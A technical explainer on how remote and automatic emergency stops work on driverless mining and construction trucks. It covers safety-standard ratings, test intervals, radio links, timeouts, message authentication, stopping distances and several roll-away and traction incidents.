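The chain above wouldn't qualify for PL d on its failure rate alone. Designers must also consider the system's architecture, its ability to detect faults, and single causes that could disable several parts at once.

ISO 13849 and ISO 19014 sort architectures into categories according to how they behave when something breaks:

| Category | What happens when a part fails |
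|---|---|
| B | One fault can disable the stop |
| 1 | One fault can still disable the stop, but well-tried components make this less likely |
| 2 | One fault can disable the stop, but the control system checks the function at intervals |
| 3 | No single fault disables the stop, though several undetected faults together might |
| 4 | No single fault disables the stop, and the system either detects faults in time or keeps working as they accumulate |

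Outside category 4, ISO 13849 caps the mean time to dangerous failure that a designer can claim for each channel at 100 years, which corresponds to about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour. A single chain without automatic checks can therefore reach PL c at best, even if its components' failure rates add up to 7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. Reaching PL d would normally require regular checks or a second channel.

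The earth-moving series makes an exception for hydraulic brakes and steering. The final draft of part 2 allows some of these systems to reach level d in category 1. Under the 2025 draft, the manufacturer would have to justify ruling out certain faults and tell owners how to keep the oil clean and maintain the system. Hydraulic brakes at level d also need a second supply of oil, or springs that apply the brakes when the pressure drops. Spring-applied brakes don't need a low-pressure warning, because they stop the machine without any action by the operator. They therefore suit a cabless truck, which has nobody on board to see a warning lamp.

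Diagnostic coverage is the share of dangerous failures that the system detects by itself. For example, ISO suggests that designers could claim 99% coverage for a valve that continuously compares two oil pressures and acts when they differ. A system that finds a fault this quickly can stop the truck before anybody needs the emergency stop.

A common-cause failure disables several parts at once. Two receivers on a truck are much less useful as a safeguard if they share a battery or an antenna. ISO counts all faults with one cause as a single fault, so a designer can't claim that receivers sharing a battery would survive its loss.

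To show that a stop meets its level, engineers list each component, how it could fail and the consequences. They calculate the failure rates, check the diagnostics and common-cause failures, and look for design errors and conflicts with other functions. If they rule out a fault as too unlikely, they must justify this in writing. The final draft of part 2 doesn't require suppliers to redo the paperwork for older systems proven in use, but they must analyse the effects of any modification. A kit that lets software operate an existing truck's brakes would presumably count as a modification.

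### Testing a stop that people rarely use

A truck uses its service brakes many times a shift, so a fault in them soon becomes obvious. But a stop handset may go unused for months, and if its transmitter fails in that time, the fault may go unnoticed until someone presses the button.

The chance of such a hidden fault depends on how often people test the stop. Suppose that undetected dangerous failures occur at a constant rate λ and that a technician tests the stop every T hours. Just after a successful test, the probability that the stop has failed is close to zero. It rises steadily to about λT just before the next test, so the average is roughly:

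average failure probability ≈ λT / 2

If undetected faults disable the stop at a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, testing once a year (every 8,760 hours) gives an average probability of failure of about 0.0044, or about one failure in every 230 emergencies. Weekly testing lowers this to about 0.00008, or about one in 12,000, because faults are found sooner, although the components themselves are no more reliable.

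The difference is larger for an all-stop that has to reach 50 trucks. If each truck's chain fails independently at this rate, yearly testing leaves a 20% chance that at least one truck won't respond, and weekly testing reduces that to about 0.4%. Yearly testing seems hard to justify at a mine where people rely on the all-stop before entering an area on foot.

IEC 61508 rates safety functions needed no more than once a year on a separate scale, based on their average probability of failure. The range from 0.001 to 0.01 counts as SIL 2, so on failure probability alone, the stop with yearly tests would qualify. But that rating applies to a single truck. Across the mine's fleet, the same stop could leave a one-in-five chance that at least one truck fails to respond to an all-stop.

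The formula assumes that each test finds every fault and that somebody repairs it immediately. Checking only that the handset's light comes on doesn't test the brake valve. Regular radio messages between the truck and the control room can test the link continuously, but they don't test the valve either. In at least some tests, someone should press the button and confirm that the truck brakes.

Responsibility for the chain is often divided, for example when a supplier builds the truck and the mine provides the radio network. The Department of Mines and Petroleum recommends in its Western Australian code that system builders supply test procedures, functional safety information and requirements for any equipment that the mine provides. The mine should then check that its radios, servers and Wi-Fi meet those requirements, and seek advice if anyone modifies them after commissioning. This is sensible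 because replacing the radios could invalidate the supplier's calculation even if the trucks are unchanged.

### What the numbers leave out

Failure rates describe parts that break at random, whereas a software design fault is present from installation in every truck that runs the same version. If the software mishandles a stop command that arrives while the truck is changing direction, it may do so every time, and a second controller with identical software would fail in the same way. The standards therefore don't assign a failure rate to such faults. They set rules for how engineers write, check and change software, aimed at preventing them.

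The rates also apply only if the command reaches the truck. A truck behind a rock wall may be in a radio shadow, where every component works but no signal arrives. If 1% of a haul road had no coverage, about 1% of stop commands to trucks on that road would fail, unless the trucks stopped automatically when they lost contact. That is more than twice the failure probability of the stop when it is tested yearly.

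A flat handset battery has the same effect as a broken transmitter, but preventing it depends on people remembering to charge the handset. A good component rating also doesn't protect a surveyor who has picked up the wrong handset.

The largest omission is probably the chance that the person fails to press the button. If a controller monitoring 100 trucks missed one emergency in ten, to take an illustrative figure, that rate would be over 20 times the 0.0044 for the equipment. An alarm could help the controller, but under the draft of ISO 19014-1 designers may not assign a performance level to a warning indicator, because it doesn't control the machine. A chain rated PL d can therefore depend on an alarm and a human reaction that have no rating.

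For many mines, upgrading a stop from PL d to PL e would therefore be a poor use of money. Better radio coverage, a charging routine and fewer trucks per controller would probably prevent more failures. Research on the human part still lags behind. In *Global Mining Automation Experience*, a review for the US mine-safety research agency NIOSH, Haight and Burgess-Limerick expect automation to improve safety overall. But they warn that mines are adding autonomous components without fully understanding how these affect the people who work with them.

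### Industry guidance and suppliers' ratings

The Global Mining Guidelines Group (GMG), a network of mining companies, manufacturers, regulators and researchers, has tried to turn these general standards into advice for mines. In 2020 it published a guideline on functional safety for autonomous systems, which GeoDrilling International reported on 20 August. According to Mining Magazine, GMG said at the time that it was unclear which existing standards applied to autonomous mining, and that some manufacturers had more mature processes for managing functional safety than others.

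The guideline gives suppliers and mines a common approach and sets out what they should tell each other when something changes (outlined in AMSJ's *Guideline for Applying Functional Safety to Autonomous Systems in Mining*). It also covers software testing, staff competence, cybersecurity and the documents suppliers should provide as evidence. Gareth Topham, a functional safety specialist at Rio Tinto who co-led the project, told International Mining that mines deal with unexpected situations every day. He argued that when a mine replaces an existing control with a technical one, it has to use functional safety principles to confirm that it has reduced the risk as far as it reasonably can. A driver's foot on the brake is an example of an existing control.

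Advice from the Global Mining Guidelines Group (GMG) also covers emergency procedures, which should explain how to stop an autonomous operation and how to approach its operating zone (Safe To Work's *GMG releases functional safety guidelines for autonomous mining*). A later GMG white paper on system safety covers software safety management, how people and systems work together, and the safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe enough to use (International Mining's *GMG tackles mine automation safety in latest whitepaper*). GMG then published its *Guideline for Applying System Safety in Mining* in December 2023. This broader approach suits remote stops well because failure rates leave out much of what can go wrong with them.

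Makers of industrial radio controls commonly advertise PL d or e, or SIL 2 or 3, for the stop function. Such a rating usually covers only the handset and the receiver, which account for less than half of the failure rate in the example above. The controller, the brake valve and the mine's network need ratings too. It is uncertain how many makers of driverless trucks publish a rating for the complete chain. A mine operator who sees "SIL 3" in a brochure should therefore ask which parts the rating covers and how often they must be tested for the rating to hold.

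## How does a stop command reach the brakes?

People can stop a driverless truck from the control room, with a portable device or with a switch on the machine's body, and the truck can also stop itself. All four methods use the same brakes, but they differ in who can use them, how far they reach and what can make them fail. The portable device's stop command is the easiest to trace in full, because Caterpillar has published instructions for its own device.

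### From thumb to brake

Caterpillar's *Autonomous Stop (A-Stop) System for Autonomous Hauling* (2012) describes a handset for the company's 793 and 797 haul trucks. When a worker presses the stop button, the handset transmits a stop signal at 919 MHz and keeps transmitting until somebody presses its reset button. A truck that misses the first signal because it is behind a rock wall can therefore still stop when it comes into view.

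Each truck has two receivers, which pass the stop command on over a Controller Area Network (CAN), the shared wiring on which a vehicle's electronic units exchange messages. One uses the truck's ordinary CAN circuit and the other uses the autonomous system's, so a single broken circuit shouldn't block the stop. But both receivers run on the truck's 24-volt supply, and a fault there could disable them together.

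A safety controller then turns the command into braking. It should be separate from the driving software, because a fault in that software may be the reason somebody pressed the button. Wen and Tan (2026), in *An ISO 13849 compatible Emergency Stop System*, built such a controller with Volvo Group for vehicles in confined areas. Two processors of different designs read the stop button independently and check each other's results. Each has a watchdog, a timer that raises a fault if the program fails to reset it on time. Wen and Tan injected faults to test these checks. They estimated that the diagnostics detect 96% of dangerous failures in one channel and 93% in the other, and that the design reaches PL d. It is a bench prototype, so the rating doesn't cover a radio link or a truck's brakes.

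The controller operates the brakes through valves. On a typical spring-applied brake, an electric current keeps a valve in the position that supplies oil pressure, and the pressure holds the brake off. When the controller cuts the current, the oil drains and springs clamp the brake. The springs also clamp the brake if a cable is severed or a hose bursts.

On Caterpillar's AD60, an underground truck, springs apply the parking brake but oil pressure applies the service brakes, according to Barloworld Equipment's *Product Safety*. A loss of pressure therefore applies the parking brake but weakens the service brakes, which normally slow the truck. ISO requires an autonomous machine to remain in a safe state if it detects a loss of stored braking energy. After an A-Stop signal, a Caterpillar truck makes a controlled stop, which presumably means it slows on its service brakes or retarder before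 the parking brake holds it.

### Four routes compared

| Route | Who can use it | Range | What it halts | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control-room all-stop | The supervising operator | Wherever the network reaches | Every autonomous machine that the operator supervises | A network or server fault, or an operator who doesn't know about the danger |
| Portable device | Anyone carrying one | About 100 to 300 m for the products described here | Every truck in range, or only the machines paired with it | A flat battery, rock in the way, or a device left in a pickup |
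| Ground-level switch | Someone beside the machine | Arm's length | That machine | The machine is moving, or the switch is on the far side |
| Automatic stop | Nobody has to act | On board the machine | That machine | A sensor that misses the obstacle, or a long wait before the truck reacts to a lost signal |

The ground-level switch depends least on other equipment because it needs no radio or battery-powered remote. But mines should check whether it acts on the brakes as well as the engine. The AD60 has a ground-level engine shutoff, and stopping an engine doesn't necessarily apply the brakes at once. Stored oil pressure can hold a spring-applied brake off for a while, so an emergency stop button needs to act on the brake circuit too.

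An automatic stop can start with the truck's own sensors, as when a Caterpillar truck brakes for a light vehicle. Malm, Pakkala and Heikkilä (2023), in *Autonomous mobile machines in mines using 5G enabled operational safety principles*, describe using long-range sensors with a low safety rating to slow the machine and short-range sensors rated PL d to stop it. They found that long-range outdoor sensors meeting PL d were difficult to obtain at the time. A truck braking from high speed may therefore rely on a sensor with a lower rating than its brake controls.

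A mine can also fit a separate collision-avoidance device. ISO/TS 21815-2 specifies the on-board messages that such a device can use to slow a machine, stop it or keep it from moving. OpenAutonomy's *EMESRT Level 9 in an Autonomous World* (2025) argues that the device is useful even on a driverless truck, because it can have its own sensors and brake when the driving software makes a bad decision. But trucks also come very close together when they pass normally on a haul road, so suppliers change the braking threshold in situations such as passing or loading to avoid needless stops. This change could delay braking if one of the passing trucks drifts out of its lane.

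### How far does the truck travel?

A truck keeps moving at full speed while the command travels, and then needs more distance to brake. If v is the speed, t the delay, a the deceleration that the brakes achieve on level ground, g gravity (9.81 m/s²) and s the downhill slope, the total distance is roughly:

distance ≈ v × t + v² / (2 × (a − g × s))

A truck moving at 40 km/h, or 11.1 m/s, travels 11 m during a one-second delay before braking. Braking at 2 m/s² adds 31 m on the flat. The same braking force adds about 61 m on a 10% downgrade, because gravity cancels nearly half of it. These figures are illustrative and do not describe a particular truck.

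| Delay before braking | Total distance on the flat | Total distance on a 10% downgrade |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 36 m | 66 m |
| 1 s | 42 m | 72 m |
| 3 s | 64 m | 94 m |

Losing a tenth of the braking force adds about 3 m to the truck's stopping distance on the flat but 15 m on the downgrade. Driving more slowly shortens the downhill stop more than a faster radio would. At 20 km/h, with the same one-second delay, the truck stops within 21 m on the downgrade, while at 40 km/h it would still need 61 m even with no delay.

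ISO's braking test already includes the time the brakes take to build up force, so a mine that uses a truck's tested stopping distance needs to account only for the added delay between the button press and the on-board command. The Department of Mines and Petroleum recommends that system builders tell mines how the system responds, for their safety plans, and a measurement of that delay would be the most useful part.

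The other person's movement also counts. Malm and colleagues use 1.6 m/s for someone walking towards a machine, which adds little in one second, but a manned pickup approaching at 40 km/h adds 11 m for every second before its driver starts to brake.

These distances show whether a handset has enough range. Caterpillar's 2012 instruction gives a range of about 300 m, while the company's *Cat Command for Hauling* now lists more than 180 m. The lower figure is better for planning. With a range of 180 m, a truck that needs 72 m to stop would leave a worker 108 m, or nearly 10 seconds, to notice it and press the button. The Wilpinjong coal mine in Australia introduced a device with a range of 400 m, which allows more time.

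Cattron's *Wireless Emergency Stops* gives a typical range of 100 m for a personal stop device. With that range, the wearer would have only 2.5 seconds to press the button in time, during which the same truck would travel 28 m. At 50 km/h on the downgrade, the truck would need about 109 m to stop, so it could run past the wearer even if they pressed the button the moment it came within range. Such a device is probably better suited to slower machines.

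### Should silence stop the truck?

The wireless-control standard IEC 62745 distinguishes active from passive stops (IEC, 2017). Broadly, an active stop is a command the handset sends when someone presses stop, and a passive stop happens when valid signals cease. A passive stop needs a heartbeat, a regular radio message whose absence makes the machine stop.

The A-Stop handset gives an active stop, so it sends nothing until somebody presses a button. The receivers on a Caterpillar truck do send a heartbeat, but only to the truck's own computers. If the handset's battery dies, the trucks keep running. Caterpillar deals with this through tests. When a worker holds down a test button for two seconds, every truck that receives the signal sounds its horn. This checks the handset and the radio path, but not the brakes. The trucks also periodically test their own equipment, as far as the antenna,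 and alert the control room to a fault.

FORT Robotics' *Wireless Emergency Stop Hardware Manual* (2021) describes the opposite design, in which the handset and its paired receiver stay in constant two-way contact and the machine stops if someone presses the button or the contact breaks. Switching the handset off also stops the machine. A red light blinks every three seconds when the signal is strong and every second when it is weak, so the user gets some warning. The battery lasts 12 hours in continuous use, so a long shift could end with an unplanned stop.

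A passive stop is safer for one person working with one machine, because hardly any fault in the link can go unnoticed, but it scales badly. If 50 people in a pit each carried a paired handset, and each handset lost contact once in 100 hours, a truck paired with all of them would stop every two hours for no reason. It would also stop whenever somebody walked out of range. Cattron allows at most five personal devices to be linked at once, which suits a small crew but not the workforce of a large mine.

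Caterpillar's instruction requires everyone working in the autonomous area to carry an A-Stop at all times. An active stop makes this practical because a truck doesn't need to stay in contact with dozens of handsets, but it also means workers have to charge and test the handsets. The handset now on sale is rated to operate from –18 to 65°C, so workers at a mine with colder winters would need to keep it warm, for example under a coat.

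### Which trucks should one button stop?

Pressing an A-Stop halts every autonomous truck within radio range. This requires no map or list of trucks, but it can halt trucks behind a ridge that pose no danger, and it can miss a truck if rock blocks the signal.

*Thou Shalt Not Move* (Capannini, Carlson and Mellander, 2021) proposes stopping only the machines that are visible from the button. The system is for factories where people share the floor with moving robots and stopping everything would be too expensive. Every machine and button registers with a server and reports its position. The server continually recalculates which machines are visible from each button, so it can send the stop commands as soon as somebody presses one. In tests with up to 8,000 randomly placed objects, the calculation for one button took less than half a millisecond on average.

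That speed is a poor guide to the total delay, because the tests left out the network and the machines. A mine would also have to trust the reported positions. If a truck travelling at 40 km/h last reported its position ten seconds ago, it could be 111 m from where the server places it. Capannini and colleagues suggest drawing machines larger than they are, and stopping any machine with an out-of-date position, whether or not it is visible. For a mine, radio range seems a better basis for a personal stop, because it will still work when the server doesn't. Visibility could help a control room decide which trucks to stop when an all-stop isn't necessary.

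### A safe message over an untrusted network

An all-stop command usually crosses ordinary network equipment that wasn't designed for safety. Engineers call such a network a "black channel": they assume nothing about its reliability and put all the protection into safety software at the two ends.

The sending software adds a sequence number, a time stamp, the identities of the sender and receiver, and a checksum to each message. The network carries the message like any other data. The receiving software checks every item and discards the message if any is wrong. If no acceptable message arrives in time, the software triggers a stop.

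| What goes wrong | Example | How the receiver detects it |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | An old "clear" message arrives twice | The sequence number has already appeared |
| Wrong order | "Clear" overtakes the stop that followed it | The sequence numbers are out of order |
| Delay | "Clear" arrives ten seconds late | The time stamp is too old |
| Loss | A stop never arrives | No valid message arrives before the timeout |
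| Corruption | Interference changes part of a message | The checksum doesn't match |
| Wrong sender or receiver | A message for truck 12 reaches truck 21 | The identities don't match |

The usual checksum is a cyclic redundancy check. The sender treats the message as a polynomial, divides it by a fixed polynomial and attaches the remainder. The receiver repeats the division and compares the remainders. With a 32-bit remainder, a randomly scrambled message has about a one in 4.3 billion chance of passing. Malm and colleagues warn that designers must still choose the polynomial carefully, because one that performs very well on average may miss a particular pattern of a few wrong bits.

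Sequence numbers reveal a missing message only when a later one arrives, so the truck can't use them to detect a lost stop command if no message follows it. The truck therefore needs a heartbeat with a timeout, or the sender must repeat the stop command until the truck acknowledges it.

Malm and colleagues cite a recommendation that communication should account for no more than 1% of the failure rate allowed for the whole safety function. For SIL 2, which allows 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, the communication limit is 10⁻⁸. This limit covers errors that the checks miss but not outages, because an outage makes the truck stop. A network could therefore meet the safety target even if daily failures made it useless for hauling ore.

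### How long should the truck wait?

The timeout is the longest time the truck can go without a signal before it stops. It must be longer than the ordinary gaps in the signal to avoid needless stops. But if it is too long, a truck that has lost contact keeps driving even when someone presses the stop button, because the command cannot reach it.

Suppose a truck should receive a heartbeat every 0.1 seconds and 1% of these messages get lost at random. The table shows the effect of different timeouts at 40 km/h.

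| Missed messages before a stop | Timeout | Distance before braking starts | Needless stops per truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 in a row | 0.2 s | 2 m | 3.6 an hour |
| 3 in a row | 0.3 s | 3 m | 1 every 28 hours |
| 5 in a row | 0.5 s | 6 m | 1 every 280,000 hours |
| 20 in a row | 2 s | 22 m | Practically none |

On these figures, half a second looks ideal, and waiting longer has no benefit. EN 13557, a European standard for cranes, sets the same limit, which Malm and colleagues consider a good starting estimate for autonomous machines when nothing better is known.

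Real networks, however, don't lose messages at random. A truck on a long haul road moves from one radio station to the next. On Wi-Fi, it has to end one connection before it starts another, often after a period of weak signal. If that leaves a gap of 0.6 seconds, a truck with a half-second timeout will stop at every changeover, even if it loses few messages elsewhere. Improving the network is a better fix than lengthening the timeout. Malm and colleagues expect 5G to help because it compares stations before switching and can use frequencies that no other equipment shares.

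The right timeout also depends on what else protects people. A remote-controlled dozer should stop almost immediately when the link fails, but an autonomous truck can often work safely through a short outage. A mine might therefore allow several seconds on an empty, closed road and much less near a workshop. It must then set its safety distances for the longer delay. It must also decide separately whether a truck may move when the link returns, which was the weak point in the Goonyella collision.

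### When the stop and the driving share a network

If the control room sends driving instructions and stop commands over one network, a single fault can disrupt the trucks' work and disable the all-stop at the same time. The controller would then be unable to stop the trucks just when their behaviour had become harder to predict. A heartbeat signal solves much of this problem, because the trucks stop by themselves when they no longer receive it. But it doesn't help if a faulty server fails to send the stop command while the network still carries heartbeats.

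A separate route for the stop command is therefore valuable. If a site needs a remote stop, ISO requires it to be distinct from the all-stop. Caterpillar's A-Stop uses its own radio link and works even when MineStar, the company's fleet software, can't communicate with the truck.

How much this helps depends on what the two routes share. If each route fails to deliver 1% of stop commands and the failures are independent, both fail together once in 10,000 attempts. If a tenth of each route's failures have a shared cause, such as an antenna mast or the truck's power supply, both fail about once in 900 attempts, which is 11 times as often. Malm and colleagues give a tenth as an example of the share of common-cause failures.

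Two radios on different frequencies can still rely on many of the same parts, including the valve and the brakes. A buyer should ask the supplier for a drawing of both routes and check where they join, which should be as close to the brakes as possible.

### Who may send a stop?

Anyone who sees a person in danger should be able to stop a truck, including a visitor who has just arrived. But if the receiver accepts every stop signal, a saboteur can stop the truck too. Requiring proof of identity guards against this, but the receiver may then reject a genuine stop because of an expired password or an unregistered handset.

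A false stop usually means lost production, while a false permission to restart could kill a mechanic. It therefore makes sense to let many people stop a truck and few people release it, as Caterpillar's system does. Every truck in range responds to an A-Stop, records which handset sent it, and stays stopped until every handset that sent a stop has also sent a "clear". Even then, the truck doesn't resume its old task, and the MineStar operator has to assign it a new one. A handset that broke after sending a stop could leave a truck stranded, but that risk seems acceptable.

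The checksum gives no protection against an attacker, who can calculate a valid one for a forged message. To guard against forgery, the sender needs to add a message authentication code, a short tag calculated with a secret key. A mine could put a key in every handset it issues, so that any of its handsets can stop any truck but a home-made transmitter can't. Checking the tag takes very little time. Most of the work is in keeping the keys up to date and cancelling those in lost handsets.

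Jamming is harder to prevent. An attacker who drowns out the radio signal stops every machine that relies on a heartbeat, which is expensive but usually safe. With an active stop, the same attack disables the stop buttons while the trucks keep running, and people may not notice until they need a button. Mines that use active stops should therefore monitor the frequency for interference.

The truck's wiring needs protection too. Wen and Tan point out that CAN lacks strong security, so an attacker with access to it could replay old messages, forge new ones or flood the circuit. Even a perfectly secure radio link doesn't help if malicious software on the truck can block the command before it reaches the valve. IEC (2025) has added cybersecurity provisions to its draft revision of IEC 62745. The Western Australian code already calls for the system builder to establish communication security,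 but a mine that connects its own servers to the system shares that responsibility.

### What changes on a construction site?

The methods above suit a place where one company controls the roads, the radio masts and everyone who enters. Quarries, where Caterpillar has automated its 777 trucks, come close, but road and housing projects are much less controlled.

The boundaries of a construction site can change within a day. A trench may cut off a haul route in the morning and a delivery may block another in the afternoon, so an electronic boundary that was correct yesterday may now run through a work area. Mines change too, and Malm and colleagues note that an underground tunnel can advance about 18 m a day, but a mine usually extends its roads and its network under one plan. A handset that stops every machine in radio range has an advantage on a construction site because it works without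 an up-to-date map.

A mine with a guarded gate and a permanent workforce can require everyone to carry a stop device. This is harder on a construction site, which also has subcontractors, such as electricians who come for two days, as well as delivery drivers and inspectors. The main contractor could lend devices at the gate and test each one before its user goes in, but would need a firm rule for when the devices run out. Keeping people without devices away from moving machines is safer than assuming a colleague will press the button for them.

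Devices from different suppliers may not work together either. IEC 62745 doesn't prescribe a radio protocol or frequency, so two suppliers' handsets can both conform and still be unable to stop each other's machines. A worker on a site with a driverless roller from one supplier and a driverless truck from another might need two handsets, and would have to choose the right one in an emergency. Fitting the same type of receiver to every machine would avoid this, if the main contractor could persuade its subcontractors to do it.

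The network is also likely to be weaker, since few contractors will build permanent masts for a project that lasts a year. They may rely on temporary Wi-Fi or a public mobile network that they don't control. Suppliers offer direct radio links that avoid both. Early in 2026, FORT launched the Wireless E-Stop Pro, a wearable device for mobile worksites. Robotics and Automation News (2026) reports that it can send a certified stop from up to 200 m away. *FORT Robotics Launches Real-Time Wireless Safety Device for Large-Scale Autonomous Operations* (For Construction Pros) adds that it uses Bluetooth, holds a SIL 3 certificate and shows the user the connection status. Bluetooth works in many countries without changes, but it shares its frequencies with much of the Wi-Fi equipment on a busy site.

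Local radio rules can shorten the range. FORT's older handset transmits at up to 1 watt at 900 MHz, but only 0.1 watts in the European Union. In open space, range is proportional to the square root of the power, so a device that reached 300 m at 1 watt would reach about 95 m at 0.1 watts. A contractor should measure the range on site rather than rely on the figure in an American brochure.

Some construction machines, such as the cabless 150-tonne truck on Chinese water projects, still have an operator nearby. FORT sells a handheld controller that can stop autonomous vehicles or temporarily take control of them. According to OEM Off-Highway's *FORT Robotics Introduces Safe Remote Control Pro*, one controller can pair with up to 30 machines. A passive stop over a direct radio link is probably the best choice for a construction site with a few slow machines and an operator who can see them.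 It needs no permanent network, and the machine stops if the operator walks too far away.

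## When can stopping make things worse?

In June 2021 a driver at an open-cut coal mine in New South Wales parked a dump truck to hand over to another driver. The main access ladder wouldn't work. After several attempts the driver restarted the truck, climbed down the emergency ladder, and used the ground-level emergency stop and isolation switch. The truck then rolled forward about 50 m, hit a windrow (an earth bank at the edge of a road or dump) and rolled back about 17 m.

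The NSW Resources Regulator's *Weekly Incident Summary Week ending Friday 25 June 2021* (2021) gives one reason the truck rolled away, which is that it was not parked in a "fundamentally stable manner". A truck parked that way is on level ground, or has its wheels in a ditch or against a hump, so it stays put even without brakes. The incident shows that a truck can roll away after someone presses the stop button, but not that the stop released a brake, because the regulator did not explain which brake had been holding the truck or why it stopped holding.

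### Cutting the power can release a brake

Other incidents have a known mechanism. In February 2023 the driver of an MT4400 haul truck was queueing on a slope with the dump brake on, a switch that holds the service brakes while a truck waits, loads or tips. After an alarm, the maintenance team told the driver to shut the truck down and isolate it. The driver walked to the front bumper and turned off the battery isolator. According to the NSW Resources Regulator's *Unintended movement of haul truck* (2023), this cut the power to the dump brake. The parking brake was off, the alarm that should have warned of this didn't work, and no other brake came on automatically. The truck rolled towards the driver, who ran back across its path and up the stairs to reach the foot brake, which a cabless truck doesn't have.

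A fault can also release the brake after the stop. One week before the 50 m roll-away, a driver smelled smoke, pressed the emergency stop and got out. After a loud bang, the truck rolled about 30 m. Early findings in the NSW Resources Regulator's *Weekly Incident Summary Week ending Friday 18 June 2021* (2021) suggested that a loose wire had shorted the supply to the dump-brake switch and started a fire behind the dashboard. The regulator advised drivers to apply the parking brake as well as the emergency stop.

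Spring-applied parking brakes clamp when the pressure drops, which should prevent all this unless a fault keeps the pressure up. In January 2021 a Cat 793D rolled 65 m from a workshop after its driver switched off the engine without selecting the parking brake. A solenoid on a brake valve had failed, so air stayed in the circuit and held the brake off, according to the NSW Resources Regulator's *Unattended haul truck rolls 65 metres* (2021). Inspectors found the same fault on another truck in the fleet.

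A spring brake can also come on too early. Komatsu's 930E-2 truck normally blocks its parking brake above 0.8 km/h, because applying it at speed damages the brake. At a Queensland coal mine, one of these trucks lost all power on flat ground. This disabled the block, and the brake probably tried to clamp while the truck was still moving. The driver reset the battery isolator and went back to work. When the power failed again, on a ramp, the truck stopped, then began to roll backwards as the driver stepped off the ladder. It rolled about 200 m, and a grader and another truck had to avoid it, according to Resources Safety & Health Queensland's *Unplanned vehicle movement* (2021).

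The Queensland case weakens the argument that spring brakes make a loss of power safe. The brakes can stop the truck safely only if they are in good condition, and an earlier power loss may have worn them. A mine should inspect the parking brake after any stop that could have applied it at speed. On a cabless truck, the control system would have to record such stops and keep the truck out of service until the inspection is done, because there is no driver to feel that something is wrong.

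### Why a loaded truck must be slow before it needs to stop

Large haul trucks control their speed downhill mainly with a retarder, which slows the wheels without using friction brakes. On an electric-drive truck, the wheel motors act as generators, and banks of resistors turn their output into heat.

In August 2018 a loaded Komatsu 830E ran out of control on a 1,250 m ramp in Western Australia and crashed, killing the driver on board. The truck reached 79 km/h on the 8 to 10% slope, although the mine's limit for loaded trucks was 20 km/h. WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 267* explains that above 25 km/h the electric braking cannot slow a loaded truck on a 10% slope. Beyond that speed the driver should make an emergency stop with the service brakes, but the recorded data show that nobody applied them.

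A simple model explains the threshold. The resistors can absorb only a certain amount of power, and power is force multiplied by speed, so the available braking force falls as the truck speeds up. If the force just balances gravity at 25 km/h, then at a higher speed v (in km/h) the truck accelerates at roughly:

acceleration ≈ g × s × (1 − 25 / v)

where g is gravity and s is the slope. The table applies this to a 10% slope and ignores the drag of the tyres.

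| Speed | Electric braking force compared with the pull of the slope | Effect at full electric braking |
|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 125% | Loses 0.9 km/h each second |
| 25 km/h | 100% | Holds its speed |
| 30 km/h | 83% | Gains 0.6 km/h each second |
| 40 km/h | 63% | Gains 1.3 km/h each second |
| 79 km/h | 32% | Gains 2.4 km/h each second |

A truck that is slightly too fast therefore becomes much too fast, and the retarder gets weaker as the need for it grows.

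The service brakes can still stop the truck, but not for long if they also have to replace the retarder. Descending that ramp releases roughly 60 to 80 times as much energy as stopping from 20 km/h on flat ground. In February 2026 a haul truck in British Columbia lost its retarder, and its service brakes got hot enough to set the wheel covers on fire, according to the Government of British Columbia's *Weekly Summary of Reportable Incidents* (2026). Losing the engine can also be a problem. Quarry Magazine's *Maintaining safety critical systems* (2007) reported a government investigation of mobile equipment whose brakes might not hold it on every grade after an engine or transmission failure. On some machines the service and secondary brakes shared components and relied on the same stored air.

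Stopping safely on a ramp therefore depends on controlling the truck's speed before it starts down. The Western Australian mine told drivers to approach the crest at 16 km/h so that they had time to engage the electric braking and settle at 20 km/h. On a driverless truck, the software has to enforce these speeds, and a separate safety controller should apply the service brakes if the truck exceeds 25 km/h. Above 25 km/h, a stop command that used only the retarder would be useless, however quickly it arrived.

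### The Jimblebar collision

The right speed also depends on the road surface. On 16 March 2019, after heavy rain at BHP's Jimblebar iron ore mine in Western Australia, an empty autonomous truck lost traction and slid into the path of a loaded one. The empty truck was doing about 14 km/h and the loaded one 27 km/h when they collided. Nobody was injured. Andrew Chaplyn, the state's director of mines safety, told the transport publication ATN that BHP had not restricted the fleet's speed because the weather had changed suddenly. The regulator issued an improvement notice.

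BHP blamed the collision on rain that had "deteriorated road surface", and it restarted operations within hours, according to Bulk Handling Review's *BHP autonomous trucks collide in the Pilbara*. The state's code of practice had no guidance on heavy rain beyond a general statement about suspending work in adverse weather, according to Mining Technology's *Two autonomous trucks collide in heavy rain at BHP's Jimblebar hub*.

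The public accounts do not include a measurement of the road's grip or establish whether the empty truck was braking when it began to slide. The Jimblebar incident is therefore good evidence that a driverless truck can lose control at low speed on a wet road, but weak evidence that braking causes the loss of control.

In other incidents, the slide is more clearly linked to the stop. Haight and Burgess-Limerick describe a truck that lost traction on a freshly watered road in 2016 and drifted out of its lane. A stop event then made it brake heavily, and it slid about 20 m and stopped 4 m outside its lane. In 2017, another truck lost traction at 47 km/h on an overwatered, curved ramp. It slowed to 9 km/h under moderate braking and stayed in its lane. When it then strayed from its path, the system braked as hard as it could, and the truck slid into a windrow, though engineers found that it had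 operated as designed.

The tyres have to share their grip between braking and steering. If μ is the friction coefficient of the road, the two together can't exceed μ × g:

braking² + cornering² ≤ (μ × g)²

Suppose the friction coefficient μ is 0.25 on a wet road, which gives a limit of about 2.5 m/s². A truck taking a bend of 100 m radius at 47 km/h uses 1.7 m/s² to follow the bend, which leaves about 1.8 m/s² for braking. On a 10% downgrade, gravity cancels 1 m/s² of that. The truck can then slow at only 0.8 m/s², about half what it could manage on a straight road with the same slope and surface. If the system brakes harder than that, the tyres slide and the truck no longer follows the bend.

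The autonomous trucks at Jimblebar could not detect a wet road and slow down, as a driver can, and relied on traction controls and on people setting speed zones. Haight and Burgess-Limerick cite an analysis by Pascoe and colleagues, who found that loss of traction accounted for 27% of the autonomous truck incidents there. Trucks also slid when they braked for suddenly detected objects, which could be as harmless as a tumbleweed. But the mine's overall rate of haul truck incidents fell by more than 90% over the four years in which it introduced automation, so these problems don't justify bringing drivers back.

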